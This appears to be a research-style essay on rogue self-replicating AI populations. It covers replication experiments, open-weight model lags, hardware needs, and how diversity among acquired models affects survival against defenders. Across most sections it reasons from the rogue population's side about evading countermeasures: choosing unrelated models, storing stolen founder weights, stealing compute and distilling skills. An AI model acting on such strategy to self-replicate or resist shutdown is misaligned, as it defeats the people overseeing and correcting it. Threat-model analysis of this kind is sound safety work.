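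The rates for Claude and Qwen are not directly comparable, because the Qwen runs split the work between two agents and the scaffolds differed. Palisade attributes most failures in the copying phase to agents running out of room for text or to slow transfers, rather than to a lack of ability. Better scaffolds might therefore raise the rates without changes to the models.

In some successful runs, the agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested it. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The researchers had chosen the model, so this shows that the agents could find a public source of weights, but not that they could find better weights.

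Replicas could also repeat the process. Replicas of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second machine and 6% against a third, compared with 19% against the first. The replicas had the same weights as the original, so the different machines probably explain much of the decline. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

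The main later result comes from Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study at Anthropic. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps, and that models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled. Qwen3.6-27B is below that size but completed Palisade's version in a third of its runs, so the result seems to depend a good deal on how researchers set up the test.

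The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises critics' objections, including that the experiments did not show self-replication because the controlling model ran on other hardware. That objection matters less for external acquisition, in which one model installs a different one.

### Telling whether a model is any good

In the Fudan and Palisade experiments, a run counted as a success once the new model responded, but a model can respond and still be useless to a rogue population. The researchers also chose the model for the agents.

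An agent could look up published scores, but developers obtain them under favourable conditions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot ran the model at maximum reasoning effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold. Many of the other gains Moonshot reported came from its own tests. An agent with a different scaffold and less computing power might get much less out of the model.

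The scaffold can matter more than the model. On the SWE-bench programming test, AISI compared new models in a minimal scaffold with older models in the best scaffold available. Historically, the new models did not match the previous generation's best agents, although the gap had narrowed by the time of the report. A population that gave up a good scaffold along with its old weights could therefore perform worse even with a better model.

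The agent's own tests would have to be fairly large to tell similar models apart. Suppose one candidate succeeds at 70% of the population's tasks and another at 60%. If the agent tries each on 20 tasks, the worse model will score higher about one time in five and tie about one time in ten. This mistake would be less serious than choosing a model that stops replicating, since the agent would still get a model that is nearly as good.

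An agent that handed over to a new model after a few successful programming tasks might leave behind a successor that declined to continue. Qwen3.5-122B refused Palisade's task in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, while Opus 4 never refused. The Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and varied with the task's wording, so they would not be a dependable barrier.

### How far behind public models are

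On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led all publicly available models with 368 points on the index that Raschka uses to compare models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind. Each model's lag has grown by a day every day since its weights came out, and the gap closes only when someone releases a better open-weight model.

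Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones, and that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The ratio between them is then

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

so if the best closed model completes 12-hour tasks half the time, the best open model does the same with tasks of about 7 hours.

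Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One possible reason is that public questions, or similar ones, end up in the training data. An agent that relied on published scores would then tend to overrate the models it could download.

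All these comparisons use closed models that customers can access. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If someone stole one of those, the resulting population could be ahead of public models by more than any of these figures.

### Skills that developers leave out

Developers can also try to keep particular skills out of their open models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material.

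Maier adds that the models had three attempts at each task. If all the tasks were equally hard, the chance of success in a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. That drop would slow an agent down but not stop it.

Other models also limit what one developer can achieve. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's figures for two of them. The earlier Kimi K3 scored 33.3%, so the new model is far better at hacking even after the cuts. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open, scored 85.7%, so a population that wanted hacking skill could download that model instead.

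Moonshot traced the model's hacking skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks mixed in with others. According to Maier, the company had not set out to train that skill. If hacking ability tends to develop alongside programming ability, developers will find it hard to improve a model's programming without also improving its hacking.

Governments might reduce the supply more than developers do. According to AsiaOne, China proposed export controls in October that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. Such rules could affect later releases but would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

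### Machines that can run the best models

Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion weights. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, K3 barely fits on one Nvidia DGX B300 server, and running it on Nvidia's B200 chips instead would take at least 16 of them. AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own MI355X chips.

Older hardware also works if there is enough of it. In July, the cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips, at $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month. Palisade ran Qwen3.6-27B on a single A100 chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour. One copy of K3 on H100s therefore costs as much as 32 to 64 copies of the smaller model.

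A server can answer many agents at once, so a thousand agents could share a single copy of K3. But shutting down that server would stop every agent that had not kept its old weights. All the agents would also be running the same weights while they used the server.

Agents that stole computing time wouldn't have to pay for it, but they would still need suitable machines. Palisade notes that only a small share of servers reachable from the internet have the right chips. A population founded on a small model would therefore mostly have other small models to choose from, at least until it could earn or steal access to a data centre.

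### How different the available models are

A model from a different company may still have the same pretrained ancestor. Two of the 32 models in the Fudan study carried DeepSeek's name, but DeepSeek had built one on Llama and the other on Qwen through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. An agent that replaced Qwen2.5-32B with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-32B would therefore keep the same pretrained ancestor.

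The same applies to the best open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more training. A population founded on K3 could become much more skilled by downloading K3.1 Pro but would probably keep many of its old weaknesses.

Leading models also come from fewer sources than the number of releases suggests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight models that lists four for 2026. Three are GLM models from Zhipu and the fourth is Kimi K3. Many other developers publish models, but agents looking for the best one would keep returning to the same few families.

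Suppose a hub offers a hundred suitable models, of which 50 descend from one base model, 20 from a second, 15 from a third, 10 from a fourth and 5 from a fifth. Two agents that choose at random will pick models with the same base about one time in three. By this measure, the hub offers about as much variety as one with three equally common base models.

Models with different ancestors can still share weaknesses, though fewer than copies of one model do. Distillation can increase the overlap, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found when they trained different models on the same teacher's outputs.

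Shared weaknesses greatly reduce the value of a second model. In the earlier example of a population under repeated attack, defenders had a one in ten chance of defeating each model in each round, and the survivors restored both halves of the population between rounds. The table adds the chance that, when defenders defeat the founder, they also defeat the second model in the same round. The 40% and 80% figures are only illustrations.

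| Second model | Chance that it fails when the founder does | Chance of lasting ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| A close relative | 80% | 43% |
| An unrelated model with some shared weaknesses | 40% | 66% |
| A fully independent model | 10% | 90% |

Adding a close relative raises the population's chances by only eight percentage points. Adding an unrelated model nearly doubles them, even though it shares some of the population's weaknesses, so it would be well worth doing if the agents could tell which models were unrelated. Published descriptions often include a model's base, but they are less likely to include which models' outputs went into its training data.

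### Weak founders and strong founders

A population founded on a small open-weight model has plenty to gain from downloading other models. Another model of the same size would add variety, and a larger one could add ability as well. The population's main problems are that it often fails to install models and rarely has a machine that can run the best ones.

A population founded on a stolen frontier model, one of the strongest in existence, is in the opposite position. Its agents would probably be good at installing models, as Opus 4.6 was, and any machine that could run the founder might well be able to run Kimi K3. But every public model would be weaker than the founder. If the founder matched Claude Fable 5.2, the agents would lose about three months of progress by switching to the best open model. They could lose more if the founder was a model its developer had never released.

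How much this matters depends on how often the weaker agents succeed. In the earlier growth example, the population grew 20% per interval. If agents with the new weights succeeded 60% as often at adding other agents, growth would fall to 8% per interval, and the doubling time would rise from three days to about a week. If they succeeded less than a third as often, the population would shrink even without a countermeasure.

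The countermeasure in that example made the founder's type shrink by a fifth per interval, so during an attack an unaffected model that grows by 8% would be far better than a stronger one that was dying out. But a strong population has difficulty timing the switch, because switching before an attack lowers its ability for no visible benefit, and once an attack has begun there may be few agents left to switch. A weak population can add a second model of similar ability at any time and lose very little.

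The founder effect might therefore last longest in the most capable populations. Such a population would be easier to destroy with a single countermeasure, but it could do more damage before anyone found one.

The strong population's disadvantage would be temporary. If open models stay about four months behind, they should match Claude Fable 5.2 by around April 2027. A population founded on a model that strong could then become more varied without losing ability, but it would have to survive until then with little variety in its weights.

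### Keeping both models

As a kind of insurance, a strong population could run public weights on only some of its machines, which would avoid most of the loss. If a tenth of the agents succeeded 60% as often as the rest, the population's average success rate would fall by just 4%. Palisade suggests that a capable rogue system might also substitute other models for its own because they need less hardware. It could then use machines too small for the founder.

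The insurance would work only if the weaker agents could manage without the founder. If they relied on it for their plans, a countermeasure that stopped the founder would leave them running but without direction.

A stolen founder is also hard to replace. If defenders wiped every machine that held a copy, the surviving agents could not download it again, as they could an open-weight model, because it was never public. The population would permanently lose its best weights, as a biological population can lose an allele in a bottleneck. The weaker agents could prevent this by storing the founder's file without running it, but a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 2.5 terabytes even at 4 bits per weight, which is more than many small machines can hold.

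Whether a small founder can keep a second model depends mostly on memory. Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, so an A100 chip with 80 GB can hold one such model but not two. At 4 bits per weight, each would take up about 13.5 GB and both would fit, probably with some loss of quality. An agent could also leave the second model on disk until it was needed.

### Training the founder further

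Further training can greatly improve a model without replacing it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3, but it scored 81% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 33.3% for K3. On another of Moonshot's tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%.

However, Moonshot had a company's resources, and its training covered hundreds of types of tasks. When AI agents tried to train small models within ten hours, even the strongest agents produced models that performed much worse than the developers' finished versions. A rogue population would probably do no better, especially since training all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it.

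A population with an open-weight founder may not need to do the training itself, because it can download the developer's next version. If the founder was stolen, the population can't do this, because the company will keep the weights of any improved version on its own servers.

Neither kind of population gains much variety by training its founder. A strong population might instead distil some of its founder's skills into an unrelated public model. That could recover part of the ability lost in switching models, and Palisade lists distillation among the ways a capable rogue system might reduce its hardware needs. But the more the new model learned from the founder, the less protection it might provide.
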